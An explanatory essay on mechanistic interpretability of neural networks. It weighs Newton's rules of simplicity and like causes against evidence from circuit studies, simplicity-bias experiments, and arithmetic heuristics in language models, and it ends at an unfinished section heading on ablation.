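# Simplicity and functional similarity as principles for interpreting the internal mechanisms of neural networks

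## Two rules of inference and the networks they are applied to

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by finding the causes of that behaviour inside the network. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs on a body of training data are good enough. The people who train a network therefore know exactly what arithmetic it performs, but usually cannot explain how that arithmetic arrives at an answer.

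This ignorance is odd because researchers have complete access to the networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can read every weight, compute every intermediate value, change any of them to arbitrary precision and repeat the experiment exactly. They compare researchers to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body. The biologist would still not know from the reactions alone what the liver is for.

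Researchers don't know which of a network's many numbers cause a given behaviour, or what those numbers do. Measurements alone rarely answer either question, so researchers also rely on two rules that Isaac Newton stated, often without saying so. The first is to prefer the explanation with fewer causes, and the second is to assign similar causes to similar effects.

### Newton's rules

Newton's rules of reasoning open Book III of the *Principia*, where he turns from the mathematics of forces to the solar system. Biener, in *Newton’s Regulae Philosophandi*, traces them through the three editions of 1687, 1713 and 1726. Newton still called them hypotheses in the first edition. Rule 1 is to admit no more causes of natural things than are "both true and sufficient to explain their phenomena". Rule 2 is to assign the same causes to natural effects of the same kind, so far as possible. Newton's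 stated reason was that nature is simple and has no superfluous causes.

Newton's use of the rules shows how they differ. The force that keeps the moon in its orbit points at the earth and, to high precision, has the same strength as the force that makes a stone fall. Newton concluded by Rule 1 that they are the same force. The moons of Jupiter and Saturn are also kept in orbit by a force that points at the central body and weakens with the square of the distance. Jupiter's pull on its moons is separate from the earth's pull on ours, so Newton could not treat them as a single force, but he could conclude by Rule 2 that they are forces of the same kind. Biener describes Rule 1 as parsimony of causes and Rule 2 as parsimony of kinds of cause.

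Rule 2 begins with "Therefore" because Newton derives it from Rule 1. Someone who gives each planet its own kind of force posits several kinds where one would do. But the derivation is partial, since a preference for fewer causes does not determine when two effects are alike enough to count as the same. Biener observes that we expect stones to fall for the same reason in Europe and America because we already take the two places to be alike in the relevant respects. Newton needed a similar premise about the heavens, that matter is the same everywhere. Without such a premise, positing a single kind of cause makes a theory shorter, but it is unclear why it should make the theory truer.

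Newton's examples of effects with a common cause include breathing in humans and animals, and the light of a kitchen fire and of the sun. The second example turned out to be wrong, since a kitchen fire's light comes from combustion and the sun's from nuclear fusion. Newton had allowed for such errors in 1726, when he added the phrase "so far as possible" to Rule 2 and introduced a fourth rule, under which conclusions from induction are treated as true or very nearly true until new phenomena require correcting them.

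According to Biener, Newton thought nature was simple because God had made it so. Interpretability researchers need another reason to favor simple explanations, based either on how training works or on what makes a hypothesis probable.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then updates these vectors layer by layer. Leaving out some normalisation steps, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) has the update in this form:

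$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, and $f_i^{l}$ is the contribution of its MLP layer. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Each part of the network computes something from the stream and adds the result back, which researchers describe as "reading from" and "writing to" the stream.

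Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head computes a query, compares it with a key at every position it can access, and uses the resulting scores to set how much of each position's value to bring over. A head "attends to" a token when that token's score is high. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains. They consist of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a simple non-linear function and adds the result back along a fixed direction. The activation of any of these parts is its value on a particular input, so it changes with the input, whereas the weights are fixed after training.

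After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix $U$, which yields one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) this becomes a way to break a prediction into shares:

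$$\text{logit}_w = \Big(h^{0} + \sum_{l} a^{l} + \sum_{l} f^{l}\Big)\cdot U_w$$

Multiplying the term for one layer's attention by the column $U_w$ gives that layer's direct contribution to the word $w$, which can be split further into contributions from single heads. This is convenient but easy to over-interpret, because a head may write something that a later head uses, and that indirect influence appears in the later head's term rather than its own.

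A component is any part of a network to which someone might attribute a role: a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a direction in activation space. A direction is a fixed combination of many activations. Directions are included because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

### Circuits and mechanisms

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces one behaviour. The best-known example concerns sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, gets about four in five of these right (79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, 2026). In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues proposed that it does so in three steps. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs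 twice. S-Inhibition Heads (S for the subject, John) then alter the queries of the Name Mover Heads so that these do not attend to "John". The Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists four S-Inhibition Heads and three Name Mover Heads.

Calling such a small set of heads "the" circuit for the task applies Rule 1, because it admits no further causes once these suffice. The size of the set depends partly on which components are tested. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLP layers, normalisation or embeddings in any of their experiments, so none of those could have been included. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which read the operations of heads directly off the weights, found 21 additional name-copying heads in the same model, only 6 of which Wang and colleagues had identified. This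 does not refute the circuit, since a head whose weights would copy a name may attend little to names in these particular sentences. Showing that a head can copy names therefore does not show that it is a cause of the answer here.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo and colleagues (2023) applied Rule 2 to the larger GPT-2 medium. They found heads that attend to the names and copy the one left over, and called them mover heads after similarly behaving heads in the smaller model. They also showed that part of the circuit does the more general job of copying an item from a list of options, so "name mover" would have been too narrow a description.

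A mechanism is more than a circuit, which on its own is a list of parts and their connections. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) follow the philosophy of science in defining a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce or maintain a phenomenon. A mechanistic explanation must therefore identify the parts and describe what they do and how their activities fit together.

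The field uses the word "mechanistic" more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four senses of the word: research that establishes causal mechanisms, any research that inspects a model's internals, the work of a particular community, and all interpretability research. Some researchers set a stricter standard than any of these and require a complete causal path from input to output. Given the text "ABABA", for example, induction heads help the model predict "B" by finding an earlier "A" and attending to the token that came after it. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this is only a fragment of an explanation by the complete-path standard, because it doesn't explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern or how it turns what the heads attend to into a prediction. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field still has no shared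 formal definition of a mechanistic description.

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook borrow three activities from the life sciences for finding mechanisms. Decomposition breaks a behaviour into sub-functions, localisation assigns each sub-function to a part, and recomposition rebuilds the system from what was learned. Their example is a curve-detecting circuit that Chris Olah and colleagues studied in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team first generated images that maximally excite individual neurons and sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families by what excited them. They then traced the connections backwards from the curve detectors and found that simple edge filters feed detectors of lines and early curves, which feed detectors of full curves.

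The neurons might instead have been responding to a few particular curved objects. The team tested this with synthetic images and found that the responses did not depend on fill or colour. They then set the weights of an artificial circuit by hand, following their own account, and it responded to the same images much as the original did. This shows that the algorithm they described is sufficient for the behaviour, but the evidence that InceptionV1 actually works this way comes more from tracing the connections. Their account is also much simpler than the circuit, reducing about 50,000 parameters to a description of a few sentences.

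Philosophers of the field disagree about what makes such a description correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network that generalises contains an explanation of its own behaviour in its internal computations, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. Williams and colleagues reject the idea of one true decomposition. They argue that mechanisms contain other mechanisms, as a firing neuron contains ion channels, and that which level matters depends on what the researcher wants to predict or control. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and aims, so the two views are closer than they look. The remaining difference still affects Rule 1. If there is a single structure to recover, a preference for fewer parts is a guess about that structure. But if the network can legitimately be divided in several ways, the number of parts depends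 on the division, and one can compare two counts only after fixing it.

### Four claims about a component

Take one of the Name Mover Heads, head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small. Researchers might claim any of the following about it, in rising order of strength:

1. Its activation correlates with a variable, such as who the recipient is.
2. Changing its activation changes the output.
3. It performs a given operation: it copies whatever name it attends to into the prediction.
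4. It performs that operation as part of a stated organisation: it attends to the recipient because the S-Inhibition Heads have steered it away from the subject.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw these distinctions in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* because researchers in neuroscience and machine learning have repeatedly taken evidence for one claim as evidence for a stronger one.

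The usual evidence of correlation is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict the variable from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present. Hu and colleagues cite work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and other work in which a probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the information mattered for behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of a representation requires more than a successful probe. For an activation $h(x)$ to represent a property $Z$, the mutual information $I(h(x);Z)$ must be high enough for a probe to succeed, and removing that information must make the model worse at its task. Putting the information into an input that lacks the property must also make the model more likely to mistake the input for one that has it.

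Interventions, such as deleting a component's contribution or swapping in its activation from another input, are evidence that the component affects the output, but they don't establish what it does. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. If experimenters suddenly silence a certain region of the bird's brain, its song breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs regions downstream, so the immediate loss of song is a bad guide to the region's own function. To establish what operation a component performs, researchers have to state the operation in advance and predict from it where the effect should appear, which later quantities should change and in what direction, and which should stay the same.

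Finding out how parts are organised takes a further kind of experiment, one that varies the relations between them. In mice, neurons in both halves of a motor area become active before a planned movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. Each result is weak evidence alone, but together they support the view that the halves are partly redundant and that each can restore the other. The analogous test in GPT-2 small is to disturb the S-Inhibition Heads and see whether the Name Mover Heads begin to attend to "John".

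The stronger of the four claims do not always imply the weaker ones. For example, a component with the same activation on every input correlates with nothing, but deleting it can severely damage the output because later layers depend on that constant.

### What "the same mechanism" can mean

Rule 2 requires a judgement that two causes are the same, and systems that process information can be the same in at least three ways. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished these in 1982. His computational level concerns what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns how a physical system carries out those steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place a network's matrix multiplications, and the hardware that runs them, at the implementation level, where knowledge is practically complete. Interpretability has to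 supply knowledge of the computational and algorithmic levels.

Two networks that both complete the sentence about the drink with "Mary" are alike at the computational level, at least on that sentence. But one may suppress the repeated name and copy the remaining name, while the other copies the second name in the sentence, a different algorithm that gives the same answer here. Two networks may also follow the same algorithm with different heads. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same over training and across model sizes, even though the components that carried it out changed. Whether those networks have "the same mechanism" depends on the level at which they are compared.

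Newton's example of fire and the sun shows the same ambiguity outside computing. Both give light because they are hot, so he was right about the common cause at that level of detail, but he was wrong about where the heat comes from. When Merullo and colleagues call a head in GPT-2 medium a mover head, they are claiming an algorithmic similarity. The head attends to candidate items and copies one, as the head it is named after does. The name doesn't imply that the two heads have similar weights or sit at a similar depth in their networks.

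## When a simpler explanation is more likely to be true

Researchers who prefer a circuit of seven heads to one of twenty need a reason to think the smaller one is more likely to be right. There are several justifications, but each depends on an assumption that may not hold for trained networks. They also justify preferring different kinds of simplicity.

### Three measures of simplicity

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three measures of simplicity, with lower values meaning simpler explanations. Parsimony is the number of entities an explanation posits, such as neurons or heads. Conciseness is description length, the number of bits needed to state the explanation to someone who already knows the background theory. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation.

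These measures can rank the same two explanations differently. Suppose a layer has 1,024 neurons, so naming one takes 10 bits, and there are two explanations of a certain output. The first says the output is a weighted sum of four neurons, with each weight given to 32 bits of precision, which takes 4 × (10 + 32) = 168 bits. The second says it is a plain sum of twelve neurons, which takes 12 × 10 = 120 bits. The first explanation is more parsimonious, but the second is more concise. Now suppose the first explanation uses neurons 200, 400, 600 and 800, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, while the neurons in the second follow no pattern. A program with a short loop can generate the first list, but any program for the second has to spell out twelve unrelated numbers. The first explanation therefore probably has the lower Kolmogorov complexity, even though it is less concise.

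Each measure has problems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and that counting entities treats very complicated and very simple ones alike. Description length depends on the encoding. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, and changing the programming language can change its value by at most a constant. That constant hardly matters for long objects, but it could determine the result in an example as small as this one.

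*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) makes a distinction that matters more for whether a model is true. A model is parsimonious by components if it has few causes, variables or mechanisms, and parsimonious by constraints if few patterns of data are compatible with it. Quantum electrodynamics has many theoretical components, but its predictions are extremely precise. Conversely, a nonlinear formula with a single adjustable parameter can fit patterns of any complexity, including the outline of an elephant.

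### The Bayesian penalty on flexible hypotheses

The best-known justification of simplicity comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the odds between two hypotheses after seeing data $D$:

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid D)}{P(H_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_2)}\cdot\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The last ratio is the prior odds, which compare how probable the hypotheses were before seeing the data. The ratio before it, the Bayes factor, compares how strongly each hypothesis predicted the data. A hypothesis that allows many outcomes spreads its probability over all of them, so it assigns less to the one that occurs.

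There are $2^4 = 16$ functions that take two yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no, because each of the four input combinations can have either answer. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that a component computes AND (yes only if both inputs are yes), and let $H_2$ be the hypothesis that it computes one of the 16 functions, each equally likely. A researcher tests all four combinations and finds that the results match AND. This outcome had probability 1 under $H_1$ and 1/16 under $H_2$, so at equal priors the odds are 16 to 1 for $H_1$, a probability of about 94%. If the researcher had tested only two combinations and both matched AND, the odds would be 4 to 1, because four of the 16 functions would fit those results. The odds favor $H_1$ because a single wrong answer would have refuted it, while $H_2$ is compatible with any result.

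*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) follows the physicist David MacKay in holding that this penalty comes from the rule itself, so nobody has to favour simple hypotheses in advance. But the result in the example depends on assuming equal priors. Suppose the researcher had no reason to expect AND and would have proposed whichever function the tests revealed. Then AND should get only one sixteenth of the prior probability of $H_2$, and the data raise its odds against $H_2$ from 1:16 to even. Interpretability researchers often form a hypothesis after looking at the activations, and an exact fit to those same activations is then no reason to prefer it.

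The penalty also applies to flexibility, which depends on how tightly a hypothesis is constrained. A hypothesis that forty neurons jointly compute AND gets the same factor of 16 as a hypothesis that one neuron does. According to Dubova and colleagues, the two kinds of parsimony agree when a model's components can adjust to the data or when people are uncertain which components belong in it. This is often true of circuits. If researchers may add any head that improves the fit, larger circuits can fit more possible results, so the number of heads roughly measures flexibility. If a theory fixes in advance which heads belong, it isn't penalized in this way for including many.

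One could instead put the preference for simplicity, usually called Ockham's razor, into the priors. The entry on Ockham's razor in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces this idea to Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, who proposed in 1921 that simpler equations should start out more probable. Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable. For example, a straight line is a parabola whose squared term is zero, so the claim that some data lie on a line can't be more probable than the claim that they lie on a parabola. A defender of simplicity priors can remove the contradiction by comparing lines only with parabolas whose squared term isn't zero, but still needs a reason to think that lines are more common.

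### Predictive accuracy and background facts

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike gave a justification in 1973 that doesn't involve prior probabilities. He scored a model by

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $L$ is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data. Lower scores are better. An extra parameter is worth having only if it raises $\ln L$ by more than 1, because a flexible model partly fits noise, and the noise will be different next time. Akaike proved that the formula gives an unbiased estimate of how well the model will predict new data.

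This argument assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old, and its goal is prediction, so the model that predicts best may leave out a real cause whose effect is too small to estimate well. Similarly, the smaller of two circuits might better predict the model's answers on new sentences from the same template, even though the attention heads it omits contribute slightly to those answers and a lot on other inputs.

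The philosopher Elliott Sober doubts that simplicity has any general justification. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he thinks that when an appeal to Ockham's razor is plausible, it is usually because of empirical assumptions. Biologists infer that the common ancestor of birds had wings because otherwise wings would have had to evolve many times. That is a good inference if wings rarely evolve, but the number of changes would be a poor guide for a trait that comes and goes easily. Dubova and colleagues give a similar example from medicine. If most drugs have no effect, it is sensible to start by assuming that an untested drug has none. Aspirin is known to affect the body in several ways, so the more complicated assumption that it has several side effects is a better starting point.

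The encyclopedia also distinguishes two uses of the razor. John Stuart Mill held that there is no point in explaining an event by A and B when A suffices. This is a "razor of silence", because it takes no position on B. A "razor of denial" concludes that B is false. Researchers who show that a few heads suffice for a task can stay silent about the rest of the network without assuming anything. To conclude that the rest plays no part, they need either direct evidence or a background fact like the one about wings, in this case that training seldom produces several mechanisms where one would do.

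### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine these ideas into a general standard for mechanistic interpretability, the Explanatory Virtues Framework. They count a property of an explanation as a virtue if it reliably indicates truth. They collect the virtues from four places: Bayesian statistics, Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between theories, David Deutsch's demand that explanations be hard to vary, and the older view that explanations appeal to general laws. For an explanation $E$, background theory $B$ and observed data $x_T$, three of their definitions are:

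$$\text{Pars}(E) = \text{number of entities in } E$$

$$\text{DL}(E) = |E|_B$$

$$\text{hv}(E) = \log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E)$$

The first two are parsimony and conciseness, with $|E|_B$ as the length of $E$ in bits for someone who knows $B$. In the third, $k$ measures complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if it sits at a local maximum of $\text{hv}$, so no small edit improves the balance between fit and complexity. Suppose a component behaves like AND on every test except one, and the explanation assigned that exception a probability of 1 in 1,000. A clause that covers the exception improves the fit by about 10 bits. If the clause adds 5 bits of complexity, the edit is worthwhile and the original explanation was not hard to vary. If it adds 15 bits, the clause is an ad hoc patch.

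When measured in bits, $\text{hv}$ ranks explanations exactly as Bayes' rule does if each extra bit of complexity halves the prior probability. So the formula already includes Wrinch and Jeffreys' assumption that simpler hypotheses start out more probable, and can't independently support it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a complete record of a network's arithmetic on an input the straightforward explanation. The record is causal, accurate and easy to test, but it compresses nothing, and few people would feel that it explained anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore rank simplicity among the three most important virtues of an explanation, along with being hard to vary and fruitfulness, which is success on data that the explainer didn't have.

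Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that current methods often neglect simplicity, but this criticism is milder than it sounds. They give circuit analysis a middling rating for simplicity, which in their rubric means that a method uses only a weak measure, such as a count of parts. Their complaint is thus mostly that researchers count components without having agreed on what makes an explanation simple, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves regard as an open question. The ratings are also the judgement of two people, who didn't test whether explanations that score well are true more often.

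Compact Proofs fares best in their comparison. It turns an explanation into a formal proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. The simpler the explanation, the less computation it takes to check the proof. When they wrote, nobody knew how to get informative proofs of this kind for much larger models.

### The case for complex models

Dubova and colleagues argue that a general preference for parsimony can hold science back. They point to very complex models that predict the shapes of proteins and improve climate forecasts. Their main worry about simple models is misspecification, where a model is so constrained that no setting of its parameters matches the process behind the data. A misspecified model can suggest patterns that aren't there. For example, simple models of brain activity have shown oscillations in data where the activity was only changing slowly across space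 and time. In another example, an analysis of LEGO sets can find that price rises with the minimum age on the box, falls with it or has no relation to it, depending on whether the analysis includes variables such as the number and weight of the pieces. Leaving a component out of a circuit could likewise change the roles the remaining components appear to have.

Misspecified models can also lead to badly chosen experiments. Dubova and colleagues describe a simulation in which artificial scientists who designed experiments around their current, misspecified models ended up with less accurate models than those who chose experiments at random. Something similar could happen to an interpretability researcher who has a three-step account of a behaviour and designs every experiment to test one of those steps.

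Some argue that complexity harms prediction less than textbooks suggest. Suppose someone fits polynomials to noisy points from a third-degree curve. A straight line is too rigid, a third-degree polynomial does well, and a twentieth-degree polynomial swings wildly between the points. But a polynomial of degree one thousand does well again, probably because many such curves pass through the points and the fitting procedure picks a smooth one. Statisticians call this pattern double descent. If that explanation is right, the fitting procedure supplies the constraint that the model lacks, and the example is a better argument against measuring simplicity by counting parameters than against preferring constrained hypotheses.

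They propose starting with a complex model and compressing it afterwards. This can produce a simple model that is as accurate as the complex one, even when a simple model learned directly from the same data would be worse. Psychologists worked in this order on a dataset of about 40 million moral decisions, first fitting a machine learning model and then using it to refine simpler theories of moral judgement. Interpretability researchers also start from a complex model, but their compressed model must match the network's mechanism as well as its behaviour. A model that matches every output of the network summarises its behaviour well, but it may work quite differently inside and so give a false account of the mechanism.

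### Training and simple functions

If the argument for simplicity depends on background facts, the facts that matter for interpretability are about what training produces. A network with far more weights than training examples can fit those examples in an enormous number of ways, most of which would fail on new inputs. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees et al., 2025) argues that networks generalise anyway because they are strongly biased towards simple functions.

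The main experiments in the preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023) concern functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are $2^7 = 128$ input combinations and therefore $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The researchers drew a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. As a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, they wrote each function's outputs as a string of 128 zeros and ones and estimated its complexity $K$ from how well the string compresses. The probability of a function fell off roughly as $2^{-K}$. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^{K}$, so the two cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. A function picked uniformly at random, by contrast, would almost always be complex.

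Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the input combinations and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit such a training set perfectly, and a random choice among them does no better than chance on the test set. The trained networks did far better than chance when the target function was simple. To check that the bias was responsible, they weakened it in one type of network by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution. The weakened networks still assigned the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times the average probability, but generalised much worse on simple targets. So the bias has to be strong enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. Experiments with two standard image datasets showed a similar pattern, although those networks were too large for the full calculation.

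This is evidence for the kind of background fact that Sober's argument requires, but that fact depends on what the world is like. According to the University of Oxford's account, written from the perspective of Mingard's team, networks do no better than guessing on average over all Boolean functions, and they succeed in practice because real data tend to be structured. The simple function a network finds may also be the wrong one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) argues that a simple solution to a problem as hard as vision probably relies on superficial features that happen to work in the training data. A researcher would then be right to look for a simple mechanism, but could easily mistake it for one that performs the task the network was meant to learn.

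The larger problem for interpretability is that this work measures functions, which are only relations between inputs and outputs. The probability of a function is the total probability of all the weight settings that compute it, tidy or not. The networks in the first experiment often computed simple functions, but each had more than ten thousand random weights, and nobody would expect to find a neat mechanism in random weights. Similarly, a network might return zero on every input because its last layer of weights is all zeros, or because two large groups of neurons compute the same complicated quantity and the last layer subtracts one from the other. The function is equally simple either way. The bias of training toward simple functions is therefore weak evidence about how many parts a network has inside or how tidy they are.

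### The same image from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of networks that behave identically but have very different implementations. These small networks take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so a single picture shows a network's entire behaviour. Each neuron's activations across all pixels also form a picture, so we can see how the network builds up its output.

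Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same image of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which networks evolved through an open-ended search with no fixed target. They rewrote it as a standard layered network without changing its computation, and trained the other network by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The neurons in the two networks look very different. The evolved network comes close to what they call a unified factored representation, in which one component handles each capability and separate capabilities don't interfere. The trained network has a "fractured entangled" representation. It is fractured because several disconnected components handle a single concept, and entangled because those components also affect unrelated concepts. In an image generator with this problem, neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the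 leaves in the background.

A researcher who follows Rule 1 would overlook fracture, because a fractured network has several causes where one would suffice. Observing outputs would not reveal it either. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can match on everything observed and still respond differently to an intervention. This is especially clear with the skull networks, because the picture already shows the output for every possible input.

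We don't know how far the result extends. Kumar and colleagues present it as a hypothesis, in a position paper about a toy domain, and they don't claim that gradient descent always produces such representations. They suspect the cause is training toward a single fixed objective, which other methods might also do. We can't tell from the skull networks whether a large language model, which trains on very varied text, faces more pressure to reuse its mechanisms or has more room for duplicates.

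### Arithmetic by many rules of thumb

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence from language models. It examines how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =". Children learn a short algorithm for subtraction at school, so a researcher who assumed that simple functions have simple mechanisms would look for something like it in the models. Nikankin and colleagues reported most results for Llama3-8B, where they first located a circuit by replacing activations with those from other prompts. In this circuit, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. The circuit retained 96% of the full model's score when they set everything outside it to its average activation.

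They then found that about 200 neurons in each of those MLP layers, or 1.5%, were enough for good performance, which makes 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one type of simple rule. For example, one neuron is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or falls within a certain interval. No single rule can answer a question, but many small increases add up, and the correct number usually ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

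They tested the account by deleting neurons. When they removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy, initially 95%, dropped by an average of 29% on prompts to which the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. The drop was partial, as one would expect if each answer depends on several rules. They also used the account to predict which neurons mattered for a particular prompt. Removing those neurons reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia, whose developers published intermediate versions, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. So the model doesn't seem to have relied on rules of thumb early in training and later replaced them with a real algorithm.

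On average, more neurons applied to the questions the model got wrong than to those it got right. The researchers had suspected the opposite, that the model gets a question wrong when too few rules apply to it. The errors seem to come from rules that fire unreliably or give the right number too little support.

Whether this result is a counterexample to simplicity depends on the measure. The explanation posits thousands of neurons, so it has little of what Biener calls parsimony of causes. But the neurons belong to a small number of types, so it has a good deal of parsimony of kinds and is much shorter than a list of 3,200 separate roles. The models also don't compute a perfectly simple function, since they make mistakes that a subtraction algorithm would not. The result does show that a short rule for a task doesn't imply a short rule in the network.

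Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the types of rule they found also reflect what they could recognise. The four models they studied store multi-digit numbers as single tokens, which makes the school method hard to apply, and a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently. Other researchers have found compact algorithms in small networks trained only on modular addition. The four models date from 2021 to 2024, so the finding may not describe how today's much stronger models do arithmetic.

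### Can a large network have a short explanation?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott use such difficulties to argue against mechanistic interpretability as a whole in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare neural networks to weather systems and brains, which have huge numbers of weakly interacting parts. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron. They think researchers should likewise study the large-scale patterns in a network's activations rather than individual neurons and circuits.

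Their strongest argument is that an advanced model is too large to explain briefly. Its weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model itself could probably be far smaller. Any explanation that short must therefore leave a lot out, and they expect it to leave out the unusual cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where failures are most dangerous. They also list methods that looked promising and then disappointed. In one case, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different dataset.

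Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite position. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithmic structure of networks that generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability would be intractable if this were false. That may be right, but it is only a reason to hope that the conjecture is true, not evidence for it.

An optimist can answer the argument from size in two ways. First, much of a model's size may be stored facts. A telephone directory is long, but one sentence can explain how to use it, and that sentence is no less correct for leaving out the numbers. Interpretability researchers also usually explain one behaviour at a time, as Olah's team did with the curve-detecting circuit, and a few sentences can be enough for that. Second, a model may need to be larger while it learns than it does afterwards, as in the compression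 results that Dubova and colleagues describe. Neither answer shows that a paragraph could explain a whole model, and Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right that it couldn't.

The argument from unusual cases is harder to answer. The arithmetic circuit kept 96% of the model's score on average, over prompts that the model had answered correctly. Researchers can learn little from that average about how the circuit does on any particular kind of prompt, and nothing about why the model fails. A short explanation can therefore be true of typical cases but useless to someone who worries about rare ones. The best reply is that researchers can sometimes use a mechanism to predict the exceptions. If a neuron is supposed to respond to answers between 150 and 180, a researcher can check what happens at 149 and 181. The failure of the guess about too few rules shows that predictions from short explanations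 are sometimes wrong, and whether they are usually right is an empirical question.

Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often keep much of their behaviour when someone removes whole layers, and they infer that single components reveal less than the organisation among them. But the large-scale patterns these critics prefer also compress the network and leave out exceptions. Dubova and colleagues mention a model of working memory with thousands of neurons that is hard to understand neuron by neuron but easier as a set of interacting brain areas. This example supports choosing a higher level of description, which mechanistic researchers can also do.

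The word "understandable" also poses a problem for optimism. Even if every network that generalises contained a short program, the program might make no sense to a person, because the definition of Kolmogorov complexity doesn't require a program to be readable. Most networks that people want to understand also generalise well on some inputs and badly on others. If an optimist replied that the conjecture only covers networks that generalise, and that the bag of heuristics generalises imperfectly, then the conjecture would not cover much of what most of these networks do.

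## What ablation and patching show about a component

Newton's first rule admits only causes that are both true and sufficient. So before counting the causes of a behaviour, a researcher has to establish that each one is a cause. In a neural network, this usually means changing a component and seeing whether the output changes. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, connect this practice to interventionism, a theory of causation. On this theory, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while every other variable stays fixed.

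The researcher also has to choose what to put in place of a component's normal activation, and whether to let the rest of the network respond. Both choices can change the result.

### Three kinds of ablation

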